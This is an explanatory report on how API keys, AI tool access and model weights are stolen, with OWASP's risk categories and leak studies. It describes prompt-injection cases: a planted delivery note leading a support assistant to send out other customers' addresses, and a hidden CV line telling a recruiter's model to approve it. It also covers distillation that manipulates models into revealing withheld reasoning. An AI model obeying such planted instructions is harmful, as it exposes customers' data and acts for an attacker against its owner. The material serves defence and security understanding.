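# Theft of API keys, tool access and model weights in AI systems

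## What can be stolen from an AI service?

A large language model is a program that reads text and writes text in reply. Most businesses that use one rent access from a developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google and build a product around it, such as a coding assistant or a help desk. A thief can steal the API key, a secret string that authorises use of the model and charges it to the business's account; the use of any tools the business has connected to the model, such as its mailbox or customer records; or the model itself, which usually belongs to the developer. These thefts harm different people, who can undo only some of the losses.

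### One request, from question to bill

Larkfield, an imaginary company, sells bicycle parts online and has a support assistant on its website. A customer writes that her order was due on Tuesday, asks where it is, and wants the delivery charge back.

Her message goes first to a server that Larkfield runs. The server adds Larkfield's standing instructions for the assistant, the earlier part of the conversation, and a list of the tools the assistant can use. It then sends all of this to the model's provider through an application programming interface (API), the set of requests that one program may make of another.

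Larkfield's server attaches an API key to the request, a secret string that identifies the account to charge. A person logging in to a website gives a password and often passes a second check, steps that programs mostly skip. Unit 42, the threat-research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains that many services let account holders generate keys so that automated processes can do without the interactive login. Unless Larkfield has set further restrictions, anyone who holds the key can use it. Anthropic's *API Key Best Practices* likens a key to a credit card number, since whoever obtains it can run up charges on the owner's account. The message goes through Larkfield's server to keep the key secret. If the website contacted the provider directly, the key would have to sit in every visitor's browser, where the visitor could read it, and OpenAI's *Best practices for API key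 safety* tells developers never to put one there.

A credential is anything that proves identity or permission, such as an API key or an access token. An access token grants specified permissions, often for only a short time. OpenAI lets some customers use access tokens instead of stored keys. The customer's program proves its identity through a trusted outside service and receives a token that soon expires. A thief can use a stolen token only until it expires, whereas a stolen key with no expiry date works until someone cancels it.

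At the provider's end the request reaches an inference server, a machine (in practice often many machines) that holds the model in memory and answers users' requests. The text now becomes text tokens, the pieces that a model reads and writes. In English a text token is about four characters or three-quarters of a word, by the estimate in OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, so a sixty-word complaint comes to about eighty of them. (The vocabulary is a nuisance here. Access tokens and text tokens have nothing to do with each other, and Unit 42 uses "token jacking" for the theft of API keys, which are neither.)

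The model works out a likely next text token from all the text so far, adds it, and starts again. Its output depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training. A large model has many billions of them. The weights and the model's code are together enough to run it. RAND (2024), a research organisation that grades defences against weight theft on a five-level scale, reports that the weights of the most advanced models fill terabytes. Larkfield never receives the weights. It sends text to the model and gets text back, so a burglar with access to every computer at Larkfield would find the API key and the customer records, but not the model.

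The model has no information about this customer's parcel, so Larkfield has given the assistant tool connections, which are links through which a model can read data or act in another system. There is one each for the order database, the refund system and the support mailbox. To look up the order, the model writes a request, which Larkfield's server carries out with Larkfield's own credentials. The server then returns the result to the model as more text.

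Many companies build such links with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting models to tools and data. Developers download its main software kits close to half a billion times a month, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement of the current version. A tool request names a tool and supplies the details. The example in the announcement calls a tool named "search" with the query "otters". In the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a host application runs the conversation, and each tool or data source sits behind a separate program. The host controls the connections, enforces consent and keeps the full conversation. The program in front of the order database should receive only what it needs and should not be able to see into the refund system.

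Most of the responsibility therefore falls on Larkfield. The protocol transmits requests for $5 and $5,000 refunds alike. An earlier version of the specification, Model Context Protocol (2025), classes tools as "arbitrary code execution", a programmers' term for something that could do anything, and calls for corresponding caution.

Suppose someone places an order with Larkfield and types a delivery note telling the assistant to fetch other customers' addresses and include them in its reply. The assistant reads the note when it looks up the order, and it may obey. This is prompt injection, text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its owner's. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's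 model to approve it. The title refers to an older attack in which text typed into a web form could run as a database command. Engineers learned to prevent this by making the database keep commands and data apart. A language model can't enforce that separation because it receives and continues a single sequence of tokens, so David C thinks there may never be a complete fix.

At worst, a prompt injection can do whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the tools. That makes a strong case for least privilege, the rule that a person or program gets only the permissions its task needs. David C cites a simple version from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, in which a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. For example, a Larkfield customer may see only her own orders. If the assistant's access token for her conversation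 has the same limits, a planted note might still confuse the model, but any attempt to look up other people's addresses would fail.

Usually nothing of the kind happens. The lookup shows that the parcel is in a depot, and the model requests the refund and writes a polite answer. Suppose the first call to the model took 3,000 text tokens of input and 100 of output. The second call, which had to repeat the first and add the lookup result, took 3,600 and 400. The output counts include any reasoning the model did before answering, because providers such as OpenAI charge for it even though the customer never sees it. At the prices on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, $8 per million text tokens of input and $40 per million of output, the conversation costs a little over seven cents. A thousand such conversations a day cost Larkfield about $73, though Fable is a needlessly expensive model for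 parcel enquiries, and discounts for repeated text would lower the figure.

### What each theft costs, and whether anyone can undo it

| What the thief takes | What it allows | Can the owner revoke it? | Who notices | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An API key | Use of the model on Larkfield's account | Yes, by cancelling the key | Larkfield, often only when the bill arrives; sometimes the provider | Larkfield |
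| Use of the tool connections | Reading or changing whatever the assistant can reach | In part: Larkfield can cut the connection but cannot recall data already taken | Possibly nobody, since the calls come from Larkfield's own assistant | Larkfield, and the customers whose data has gone |
| A copy of the weights | Running the model on other machines, without the provider's monitoring | No | The provider, if it catches the copying; it cannot see later use | The provider, and anyone harmed by misuse of the model |

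Larkfield can cancel a stolen key in a moment by deleting it in its account settings, and requests that carry the key then stop working. If Larkfield has followed Anthropic's advice and uses different keys for development, testing and the live service, only the one that used the stolen key has to stop. Noticing the theft is harder, because many providers set no limit on use and add up the charges at the end of a billing cycle, as Unit 42 points out. Its responders have seen a stolen key run up nearly a million dollars in charges before anyone contained the theft. Victims have very little recourse to get such money back. OpenAI warns that a key can also expose some of the data in the account, and cancelling the key does not undo that exposure.

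Theft of tool access is worse, at least for a company like Larkfield. The person who wrote the delivery note never held a credential. Every lookup came from Larkfield's server with a valid access token, so in the logs the theft looks like the assistant's normal work of looking up orders. David C recommends recording tool use in some detail and watching for failed calls, because an attacker will probably need several attempts to get the wording right. A thief could also steal the access token itself and use it without the model, in which case the requests might at least come from an unfamiliar place. Once Larkfield notices the theft, it can disconnect the database within minutes and may even reverse a false refund, but it can't undo the disclosure of ten thousand home addresses.

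The loss is more complete when weights are copied, because the thief no longer needs the provider. RAND lists only two further requirements for running a stolen model. One is computing power, which it estimated in 2024 would cost less than half a cent per thousand text tokens, compared with a reported $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4. The other is the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, which an engineer can memorize and a thief might be able to infer from the weights. Once the thief has the model running, the provider has no account to close and no log to read. By RAND's count, at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had already leaked irreversibly by 2024. The provider's main advantage is that weights are large, and terabytes leaving a data centre are much easier to spot than a short key leaving a laptop.

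Attackers can also steal a developer's secret know-how for building better models, which plays no part in handling customer requests. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) argue in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that this know-how is harder to guard than weights. A company can keep weights on a few secured servers, while know-how is spread across code, documents, conversations and employees' memories.

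### Three things called "model theft"

People use the phrase "model theft" for stealing access to a model, imitating a model from its answers, and copying its weights. *LLM10*, the 2023 entry on model theft in a widely used list of risks from the software-security group OWASP, covers all three. Judging by the ten categories in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, the 2026 list has no separate entry for model theft.

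Someone who steals access to an AI service can get answers from the model but does not get a copy of it. Security researchers call this LLMjacking, and a stranger using Larkfield's key is an example. The thief loses access when the key stops working.

Model extraction means recovering a model's parameters or behaviour from the outside, using its answers. The best-known method is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The technique is legitimate in itself, and developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller and cheaper ones, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges. Anthropic accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. That averages under 700 exchanges per account,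 so any one account could look like it belonged to an ordinary busy customer.

Distillation lets someone imitate a model without copying its weights. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a campaign in the summer of 2026 in which the operators manipulated the model into reproducing reasoning that OpenAI normally withholds. They did not break encryption or compromise a database. An imitator ends up with a different model, with its own weights, that behaves to some extent like the original, whereas someone who copies the weights has the original itself.

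Whether imitation is theft is an open legal question. Anthropic alleges breaches of its terms of service and regional restrictions, which is different from alleging theft of property. Karim (2026), in *Stealing the mind of a machine*, asks whether, if nobody holds copyright in a model's outputs, training on them is theft or merely learning. Using false accounts would be a separate wrong in either case.

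The categories also overlap in practice through relays, intermediaries that resell access to AI providers. Unit 42 reports that many relay operators rely on stolen credentials, because they could not profit from reselling at a discount if they paid full price. In a joint advisory of September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese companies of distilling American models, and Chinese developers of reaching those models through relays. Larkfield's key could easily end up at a relay. Larkfield would then pay for the queries while an unknown company trained a model on the answers, without anyone copying the provider's weights. Even if Larkfield cancelled the key the same afternoon, that company would keep the answers it had already collected.

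## How does OWASP classify these thefts?

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation that publishes free guidance on software security. It is best known for its list of the ten worst risks to web applications, and since 2023 it has kept a similar Top 10 for applications that use large language models. OWASP calls the LLM list a "standard awareness document" and a starting point for developers new to the subject. The list has no legal force, and a company can't pass or fail it. But auditors and corporate buyers treat it as a baseline, according to Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a guide from a company that sells security testing for AI agents. A theft with no obvious place on the list may therefore get less attention than it deserves.

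In the spring of 2023, the list's founder, Steve Wilson, gathered papers and blog posts on LLM security, summarised them with ChatGPT, and had it draft a Top 10 in the style of OWASP's web list, as he recounts in O'Reilly's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*. Hundreds of specialists have since contributed. OWASP (2024) announced the second edition, labelled 2025, in November 2024, and OWASP (2026) published the third on August 3, 2026.

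### The entries that matter for theft

The same OWASP entry number can refer to different risks in different years. LLM06 was Sensitive Information Disclosure in 2023, Excessive Agency in 2025 and Unbounded Consumption in 2026. The 2026 column below follows the order in *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* by HackerDNA, a security-training company that checked the titles against OWASP's repository.

| Risk | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
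|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential data gets out | LLM06 Sensitive Information Disclosure | LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure | LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure |
| The model can do more than its task needs | LLM08 Excessive Agency | LLM06 Excessive Agency | LLM03 Excessive Agency |
| The model's tools are badly designed | LLM07 Insecure Plugin Design | No separate entry | No separate entry |
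| Users learn the application's hidden instructions | No separate entry | LLM07 System Prompt Leakage | LLM08 Hidden Context Exposure |
| Someone uses the model to excess | LLM04 Model Denial of Service | LLM10 Unbounded Consumption | LLM06 Unbounded Consumption |
| Someone copies the model | LLM10 Model Theft | Partly in LLM10 Unbounded Consumption | Partly in LLM06 Unbounded Consumption |

A credential that an application leaks fits most naturally under Sensitive Information Disclosure. The 2023 entry covered what an application might reveal in its output. The 2026 entry covers disclosure through any unauthorised channel, and Respan's examples include the details a model passes to a tool, its intermediate reasoning, the application's logs, and the timing of its responses.

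The category is loose. In *Thoughts on the 2025 OWASP Top 10 for LLMs release*, rharang, who works in LLM security and contributed to the previous edition, complained that the 2025 version mixed up leaks of training data, user inputs and technical details about the model. rharang also pointed out that one of the recommended defences, homomorphic encryption (computing on data without decrypting it), protects a user's questions from an untrustworthy host but doesn't stop a user from extracting secrets by asking questions.

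OWASP defines Excessive Agency more clearly and gives it three root causes: excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy. In Respan's examples, a tool that only needs to read a mailbox can also send from it, a connection meant for reading a database logs in with permission to delete records, and a high-impact action runs without anyone confirming it. The entry applies whatever made the model misbehave. rharang would have called it "Failure to Implement Least Privilege", which is a better name. When OWASP dropped Insecure Plugin Design in 2025, Excessive Agency took over part of it. By Respan's account, Excessive Agency now covers what a tool may do, and Supply Chain covers where the tool came from.

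System Prompt Leakage concerned an application's standing instructions to the model, such as the ones Larkfield's server adds to every customer's message. In 2026 OWASP widened it to everything the application shows the model and hides from the user, including descriptions of the available tools, and renamed it Hidden Context Exposure. OWASP advises developers to assume that users can discover all of it. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by a maker of security-testing software, the 2026 text also treats credentials in the hidden context as sensitive information disclosure. If a developer at Larkfield had pasted an API key into the instructions, the mistake would therefore count under both headings.

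### Where Model Theft went

OWASP's 2023 entry on model theft covered stealing the model itself as well as imitating it. Its examples included an attacker who gets into a company's model repository through a misconfigured network and a disgruntled employee who leaks the model. In the other examples, the attacker queries the model. The attacker could collect enough answers to build a partial copy, have the model generate training data for another model (functional replication), or use a side channel, which reveals secrets through by-products of a computation such as its timing.

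The 2025 edition has no separate entry for model theft. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* groups extraction, functional replication and side channels with attacks that crash a service or run up its bill. Its examples don't include theft by intruders or disgruntled employees. The definition largely excludes these cases because it concerns applications that allow "excessive and uncontrolled inferences", where inference is the work a model does to answer a request. Someone who copies the weights off a server doesn't need to send the model any requests.

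The 2025 entry keeps the 2023 entry's defences against break-ins in nearly the same words. It recommends strict access controls on model repositories, a central inventory of models, and approval steps for putting a model into service. Its reading list includes an account of how Meta's LLaMA model leaked and RAND's report on protecting weights. rharang objected that a model inventory doesn't seem to address unbounded consumption. It doesn't, and the editors probably kept the old entry's defences but dropped the attacks that some of them were meant to stop.

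The 2026 edition doesn't seem to have fixed this. Respan says that Unbounded Consumption includes model theft "through cloning", and Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* describes the entry similarly. None of the entries, as Respan and HackerDNA summarize them, covers an intruder who copies the weights. Supply Chain comes closest, but it concerns models that are already compromised when they arrive.

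OWASP covers stolen API keys under several entries. If the application reveals the key, that is Sensitive Information Disclosure, and possibly Hidden Context Exposure too. The thief's use of the key falls under Unbounded Consumption, where the 2026 text, as quoted by Invicti, lists "stolen credentials" as one way to trigger expensive computation at someone else's cost. The model plays no part when a programmer leaves a key in a public file or malware takes one from a laptop, so these thefts have no clear place in the list until the thief starts running up charges.

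These gaps matter more to a company that runs its own proprietary model, which could work through all ten entries without asking who can copy the model's weights. The list is mainly for people building applications, and most of them, like Larkfield, rent their models and have no weights to guard.

OWASP covers some of these gaps in other documents. A Japanese translation of the 2025 entry, OWASP's *LLM10:2025 無制限の消費 (Unbounded Consumption)*, cross-references a Model Theft entry in an older OWASP list for machine learning in general. OWASP also released a guide to data security in generative AI in March 2026, which lists "Agent Identity & Credential Exposure" second among 21 risks, according to OWASP's *GenAI Data Security Initiative*.

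### How OWASP made the 2026 ranking

The first two editions of OWASP's list ranked risks by practitioners' votes. For the third, the project also gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. It built classifiers that sorted 6,639 of them by type of risk. The other 1,075, about one in seven, had too little detail to sort. The vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter. According to ReversingLabs, a software-security company, project leaders gave the vote more weight because a single noisy year of data might otherwise override the practitioners' collective judgement.

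The voters' rankings matched the incident data on Sensitive Information Disclosure, which stayed second, and Excessive Agency, which rose from sixth to third. Invicti calls disclosure the one entry with full agreement, while a sponsor quoted in the press release from OWASP (2026) says the agreement was clearest for Excessive Agency. The widest gap was over misinformation, which voters ranked near the bottom but which was near the top in the incident data.

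Prompt injection kept first place even though the incidents alone would have put it outside the top ten. A weighted average of ranks is unlikely to produce that result. Prompt injection came first in the vote and eleventh at best in the incidents, so it would average no better than 3.5, behind any entry that came second in both. Presumably the project combined scores of some kind, so that a big lead in the vote counted for more than one place.

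OWASP attributes the low count for prompt injection to a "defense effect", in which teams fight the attack so hard that few clean cases reach a public database. That may well be right, but the count would also be low if attackers rarely tried it. Telling the two apart would require counting attempts as well as successes. David C gives a better argument for ranking prompt injection first, which is that the flaw may never be completely fixed. Wilson told ReversingLabs that in 2023 it had seemed developers could largely avoid prompt injection with enough care, and that this proved false.

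One incident can also fit several OWASP categories. If a planted message makes an assistant send out customers' addresses, the cause is prompt injection, the result is sensitive information disclosure, and the assistant probably had excessive agency too. If each incident can have only one label, the choice of label could move many incidents up or down the table.

For theft, under-reporting is probably the biggest problem. Vulnerability databases mostly record flaws in software products, and a leaked key is usually one customer's mistake. If Larkfield found a stranger using its key, it would cancel the key, argue with the provider about the bill, and have little reason to tell anyone else. A developer whose weights were stolen might not know, and if it did, it would have strong commercial reasons to keep quiet. A small number of recorded thefts is therefore weak evidence that theft is rare.

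A count of incidents also doesn't measure severity. The one or two leaks of leading models that RAND counted would be a tiny share of 6,639 incidents, but one such leak could matter more than thousands of stolen keys.

I read the ranking as a summary of what practitioners worry about, adjusted modestly using public records. It is reasonable evidence that over-privileged assistants now cause real trouble, since these two imperfect sources agree. It can't show that a risk has shrunk, because it only ranks risks against each other. For example, Improper Output Handling, which concerns programs that trust a model's output without checking it, fell from fifth to tenth while OWASP was widening its scope. The ranking is also almost no guide to how often people steal models.

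Not everyone accepts the conclusion about agency, either. Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that restricting an AI system's freedom to act also limits its ability to find and repair its own security gaps. That might hold for a system that maintains software, but it is hard to see how being able to read every customer's address would help a parcel-enquiry assistant repair security gaps.

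### The separate list for agents

In December 2025 OWASP published a second ranking, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* describes the agentic list's subject as AI systems that plan and use tools. The 2026 LLM list states that it covers models as components inside an application, while the agentic list covers models that act, with tools to call, memory that lasts between sessions, and effects on other systems. Many real incidents fall on the boundary between the two, and OWASP advises people to read both lists. The LLM list's entries on Excessive Agency and Unbounded Consumption each refer readers to the agentic list.

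Two of the agentic entries apply directly to stolen tool access. In tool misuse, an agent does harm with a tool it is allowed to use. In identity and privilege abuse, the harm comes from the credentials or permissions an agent holds or inherits. The planted delivery note at Larkfield could involve both. The assistant is allowed to look up orders, so using the lookup to collect strangers' addresses is tool misuse. It is also privilege abuse if the lookup succeeds because the assistant uses Larkfield's own broad access, while the customer who wrote the note could see only her own orders.

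## How do API keys get into the wrong hands?

A plain API key works for whoever holds it, usually from any computer. Google says in the documentation for its Gemini language models that its standard API keys "don't identify a caller". Google uses them to identify which project to bill. When someone copies a key, the owner still has the original, so nothing seems to be missing.

Keys are also hard to keep in one place. A person can memorise a password, but Larkfield's server has to read its key from a file or a setting every time it starts, and programmers copy, share and back up those files as part of ordinary work. Leaked keys also tend to stay usable. GitGuardian, which sells software for detecting leaked credentials, retested some that had worked in 2022 and found that more than 64% still worked in January 2026, according to its annual report, *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026).

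### Public code

In the best-known kind of leak, a programmer types a key straight into a program to get it running, then uploads the program to GitHub, a site where people store and share code. Anyone can read a public project there, including its earlier versions, so the key stays readable even if the programmer deletes it the next day.

GitGuardian scans public commits (saved batches of changes) for secrets, its word for credentials of any kind written into code. In 2025 it found 28.65 million new secrets, 34% more than in 2024. Of these, 1,275,105 were for AI services, up 81%, including 113,000 keys for DeepSeek.

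GitGuardian has a commercial interest in alarming numbers. The 34% rise in leaked secrets was smaller than the 43% rise in public GitHub commits, to about 1.94 billion, so the number of secrets per commit fell by around 6%. Leaks of AI keys grew much faster than commits, though far more people probably had AI keys in 2025 than in 2024.

The total overcounts usable keys, because a string that looks like a key may be a dummy or a real key that its owner has already cancelled. But it also misses many secrets. GitGuardian estimates that companies' internal projects are about six times as likely as public ones to contain a secret, and an intruder who gets into one can read everything there. About 28% of the incidents GitGuardian sees start entirely outside code, in chat and ticketing tools such as Slack and Jira, often because someone pasted in a credential while trying to fix something urgent.

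Files that set up tool connections are a newer source of leaks. An MCP configuration file lists the tool programs that an assistant can use, and often contains the credentials they need. GitGuardian found 24,008 unique secrets in such files on public GitHub and confirmed that 2,117 (8.8%) were valid. The true share may be higher, because GitGuardian can't check every type of credential automatically.

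GitGuardian puts much of the blame on popular setup guides that tell developers to write keys directly into the file. Suppose a Larkfield developer followed one of these guides to connect a coding assistant to the order database, then uploaded the whole project folder. Anyone who found the file could log in to the database without tricking a model into looking anything up.

### Do AI coding tools cause leaks?

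Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, can add its name to the commits it helps write. In 2025, those commits leaked secrets at a rate of 3.2%, compared with 1.5% for all public commits, according to the GitGuardian figures behind SC Media's headline *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets*.

This is a correlation, and the size of the commits might explain most of it. NHI Management Group, which runs courses on managing the credentials that programs use, notes that Claude Code's commits are larger, often with twice as many lines. The rates also seem to be secrets per hundred commits rather than the share of commits with a leak, because 28.65 million secrets divided by 1.94 billion commits comes to 1.48%. On that measure, commits twice the normal size would have a rate of about 3% even if each line were no riskier than average.

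People who used Claude Code in 2025 were also probably more likely than the average GitHub user to be building something that needed an AI key.

NHI Management Group calls the 1.5% a human-only baseline, but GitGuardian calculated it from all public commits, including those that people wrote with AI and didn't label. If AI tools do cause leaks, the unlabelled commits raise the baseline, so the comparison understates the effect.

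Labelled AI commits were probably too rare to explain much of the rise in leaks, even if Claude Code caused the whole gap in leak rates. In a search of 589,798 commits to heavily used open-source packages, *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* (2026) found explicit signs of AI help in 2.93% over the year to July 2026. If the share were similar across public GitHub, doubling the leak rate of those commits would add about 3% to total leaks, which rose by 34%. The search missed undeclared AI use, so the true share of AI-assisted commits is higher, perhaps much higher.

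GitGuardian warns against blaming the gap simply on the tool, since developers decide what code to accept and can override the tool's warnings. But developers would have that responsibility even if the tool did make leaks more common. A better test would follow the same developers before and after they started using an assistant, and count secrets per line of code. Without such a test, the claim that AI coding tools cause leaks is plausible but unproven.

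### Web pages

Keys also end up in the code of web pages, despite warnings like OpenAI's. In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) looked for them in a September 2025 archive of the landing pages of about 9.3 million domains. The archive recorded full page loads, including any scripts that a page fetches after it opens.

Researchers used an open-source scanner to find about two million strings that looked like credentials for 14 services. They tested the strings by sending harmless requests to those services, and 1,748 worked. Nearly all the others were never credentials, mostly because the scanner's pattern for GitHub also matches many ordinary identifiers. OpenAI's keys are easier to recognise, and 181 of the 1,037 strings found for it worked. The rest were mostly keys that someone had already cancelled or replaced. Overall, fewer than one in a thousand strings worked,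 so any count of untested strings deserves some suspicion.

Many of the developers who exposed keys had tried to protect them. A careful programmer stores the key as a private setting on the server and refers to it in the code only by the setting's name. Before the site goes live, a build tool combines the scripts into one file, called a bundle, for visitors to download. A badly configured tool replaces the setting's name with the key itself, so visitors download the key with the bundle. Scanning the source code doesn't find the key because the source still contains only the name. Demir and colleagues found 84% of the exposures in JavaScript, the language that browsers run, and 62% of those were in bundles.

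The researchers emailed the owners, and 40 replied with an explanation. Eight blamed bundling. Others had left a key in after testing or inherited one with an older codebase. One developer had exposed a key on purpose and disguised it so that scanners wouldn't flag it. The site's own developers aren't always responsible, since 24% of the OpenAI keys turned up in scripts that pages loaded from elsewhere.

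Exposed keys stayed online for an average of 12 months, but Unit 42 has seen attackers use an exposed credential in a relay within minutes. Two weeks after the emails, about half of the exposed keys no longer appeared on the pages, but owners had revoked only about a quarter. Anyone who copied a key can still use it until the owner revokes it.

The 1,748 figure is a minimum because the scan covered only landing pages and looked for keys from only 14 services. OpenAI was the only specialist AI developer among those services, so the scan didn't look for Anthropic's keys, for example.

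### Google's public keys

Google turned harmless public API keys into keys that needed to be kept secret by changing what they could access. For years it had told developers that keys for services such as Google Maps were not secrets, and its instructions had them paste the key into the web page. This made sense while a key did little more than identify which project to bill. Then Google launched the Gemini API, which accepted the same kind of key.

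*Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* (Leon, February 2026) explains how published Google keys came to give access to Gemini. A company creates a key for a map and publishes it on a web page, as instructed. Years later, one of its developers turns on Gemini in the same Google Cloud project. Unless somebody has restricted the old key to particular services, it now works for Gemini too, and Google sends no warning. New keys had no such restriction by default. Anyone who copied the key from the page could then use Gemini at the company's expense and read files the company had uploaded to it.

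Leon scanned the November 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found 2,863 working keys with this problem. Their owners included financial institutions, security companies and Google. One of Google's keys had been on a public page since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed. Leon's employer, Truffle Security, sells secret scanning, but Google accepted the finding and asked for the full list of keys.

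The real number was probably higher, because archives such as Common Crawl miss keys that appear only after a page's scripts run. Demir and colleagues make this criticism of an earlier Common Crawl scan, also by Leon. They also object that the scan didn't separate secret keys from ones that are safe to publish. That is normally a fair complaint, but a Google key that was safe to publish when its owner created it may not be safe now.

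Leon reported the problem to Google on November 21, 2025, and four days later Google replied that the behaviour was intended. After Leon sent examples from Google's own websites, Google reclassified the report as a bug on December 2. Later that month it began blocking exposed keys from Gemini. The delay mattered to customers, and heise online's *Google's unprotected API keys a security and cost risk* describes a three-person startup that faced bankruptcy over its bill.

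Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) describes a more thorough fix, which Google made in stages. In May 2026, Google blocked unrestricted keys that had been dormant for a long time. On June 19, according to Google, Gemini stopped accepting all unrestricted keys. Google is replacing the old keys with "auth keys", each of which belongs to a service account (an identity for a program) and by default works only with Gemini. A thief can still use a stolen auth key until Google or the owner blocks it, but a map key should no longer gain access to Gemini by accident.

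Google also planned for Gemini to reject every old-style key, restricted or not, from September 2026, but that step may have been delayed. Abbi Labs' *Is the Google API key (AIza...) in your frontend safe?* (2026), a guide from a company that scans apps for leaks, was current as of November 29 and mentions only the rejection of unrestricted keys. It also warns that AI coding agents sometimes recreate the old problem by reusing an app's public key for Gemini and adding Gemini to the list of services the key may call.

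### Model hubs, logs and gateways

Model hubs are sites where people publish models and small apps that run them. For *Your Space is My Zone*, Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026) collected 972,546 public apps from the hubs Hugging Face, Replicate and ModelScope. They scanned the apps' source code and any container images they could download. A container image is a package holding a program and everything it needs to run. They found 3,418 unique leaked credentials in 4,846 apps, or about one app in 200.

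Relatively few of these seem to have been keys to AI models. The most common type, with 662 cases, was the RSA private key, which programs use for encryption and proving identity. Keys for Alibaba's cloud came next with 145, then Hugging Face keys with 125. The total counts what a scanner recognised, so it isn't comparable with Demir and colleagues' count of keys that worked. It also leaves out private apps, including those that companies run internally.

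Leaks on hubs spread through copying, because a developer who builds on someone else's image also copies any credentials inside it. One of Replicate's official apps contained an access token for the Replicate team's Hugging Face account, and the same token was in 76 other apps.

Hubs advise developers to store credentials on a separate settings page. That keeps them out of the code, but an app can still print them in its log, its record of what it does. Hugging Face let any user read the logs of public apps, although it hid the button for this. Gu and colleagues' software flagged 936 apps that had followed the advice and might be leaking credentials through their logs. The researchers checked 500 by hand and confirmed that 94 were leaking credentials. Many of the others were harmless, for example because they printed only the first few characters of a key. At that rate, about 175 of the 936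 would be leaking credentials.

Apps can also expose their users' keys. Some apps ask each user to supply their own key, and 138 apps appeared to log credentials that users had typed in, such as OpenAI keys. A Larkfield employee who tried a stranger's demo with the company's key could leak it without using Larkfield's systems. Separately, models can reveal credentials in their answers.

Companies that use several AI providers often send their requests through a gateway, a server that holds the keys for all of them. Unit 42, whose parent company sells a gateway, recommends them partly because they keep keys off developers' machines, but they also put many keys in one place. Digital Matters' *AI Agents Are Hunting Exposed AI Gateways for API Keys* (2026), citing findings by Amazon, reports that AI agents are now scanning for exposed gateways.

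### Stolen machines and accounts

Many thieves break in to get keys instead of waiting for someone to expose them by mistake. Unit 42 describes attackers who get into developers' accounts by phishing, which tricks people into giving up their logins, or by using information stealers, which are malware that searches a computer for saved passwords and keys.

Others put malicious code in the software that developers install. Most programs rely on packages, which are code that other people have published for reuse, and few developers read all of it first. In the Shai-Hulud attacks, criminals spread malicious packages through npm, a registry for JavaScript code. According to Unit 42, the packages collected credentials from each machine that installed them and infected any other software that the developer later released, which could then infect the people who installed it.

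A second wave began on November 24, 2025. The attackers used victims' own access tokens to create projects on GitHub, then uploaded the stolen credentials there. GitGuardian analysed the uploads and found 294,842 copies of 33,185 different secrets, taken from 6,943 machines. Of these machines, 59% were build servers, which test and package code automatically and may hold credentials for every system they deploy to.

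These figures describe the victims of one attack, not developers in general, and they cover all kinds of credentials. Unit 42 thinks credentials stolen in such attacks could supply relays for years. That is a guess, but it is more plausible because many of the credentials from 2022 still work.

A stolen administrator account can be worse than a stolen key. Unit 42 reports that attackers use developers' privileged accounts to create new API keys, switch on more models, remove spending limits, and disable alerts and logging. Larkfield could then cancel every key its staff remembered creating and still be paying for the use of a key the thief had created.

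## How can a model reveal secrets?

A model can reveal only what is in its weights or in the text it receives with a request. Secrets get into the weights through the training data. They get into the text when a developer writes them into the hidden instructions, when a search fetches a document that the user has no right to see, or when data carries over from another user or an earlier session. OWASP's entry on Sensitive Information Disclosure covers much of this, and leaks of hidden instructions have a separate entry. Some of these leaks happen without an attacker. Because the causes differ, a fix for one often does nothing for the others.

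### Memorised keys

AI developers train models on large amounts of public code, including files where programmers have left API keys. The model learns to predict this text, and because keys are random strings with no pattern to learn, it can only predict them correctly by memorising them. Memorisation is more likely if a key appears in many files or next to distinctive code, such as the address of the service it unlocks. The model may then include the key in its answer when someone asks for similar code.

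Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Secrets Extraction Against Black-Box LLMs*, tested whether an outsider who sees only a model's answers could recover API keys from its training data. They planted keys in three small models with public weights by training them further on code containing 100 keys for each of five services. They then had each model complete slightly altered versions of the standard code for calling a service, and trained a second model to imitate its answers, a narrow use of distillation. The researchers could search the imitation freely, see the probability it gave each token, and discard candidate keys that looked invented.

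On average, the method recovered about 35 of every 100 keys from two of the models and 49 from the third. Results ranged from 5 of 100 keys for the payment company Stripe to 65 of 100 for Google. Simply taking each model's most likely completion recovered between 28 and 44 on average, so most of these keys could be recovered without the elaborate method. Only about 2% to 24% of the plausible-looking candidates were real, depending on the service, and a thief would have to test them to find out which.

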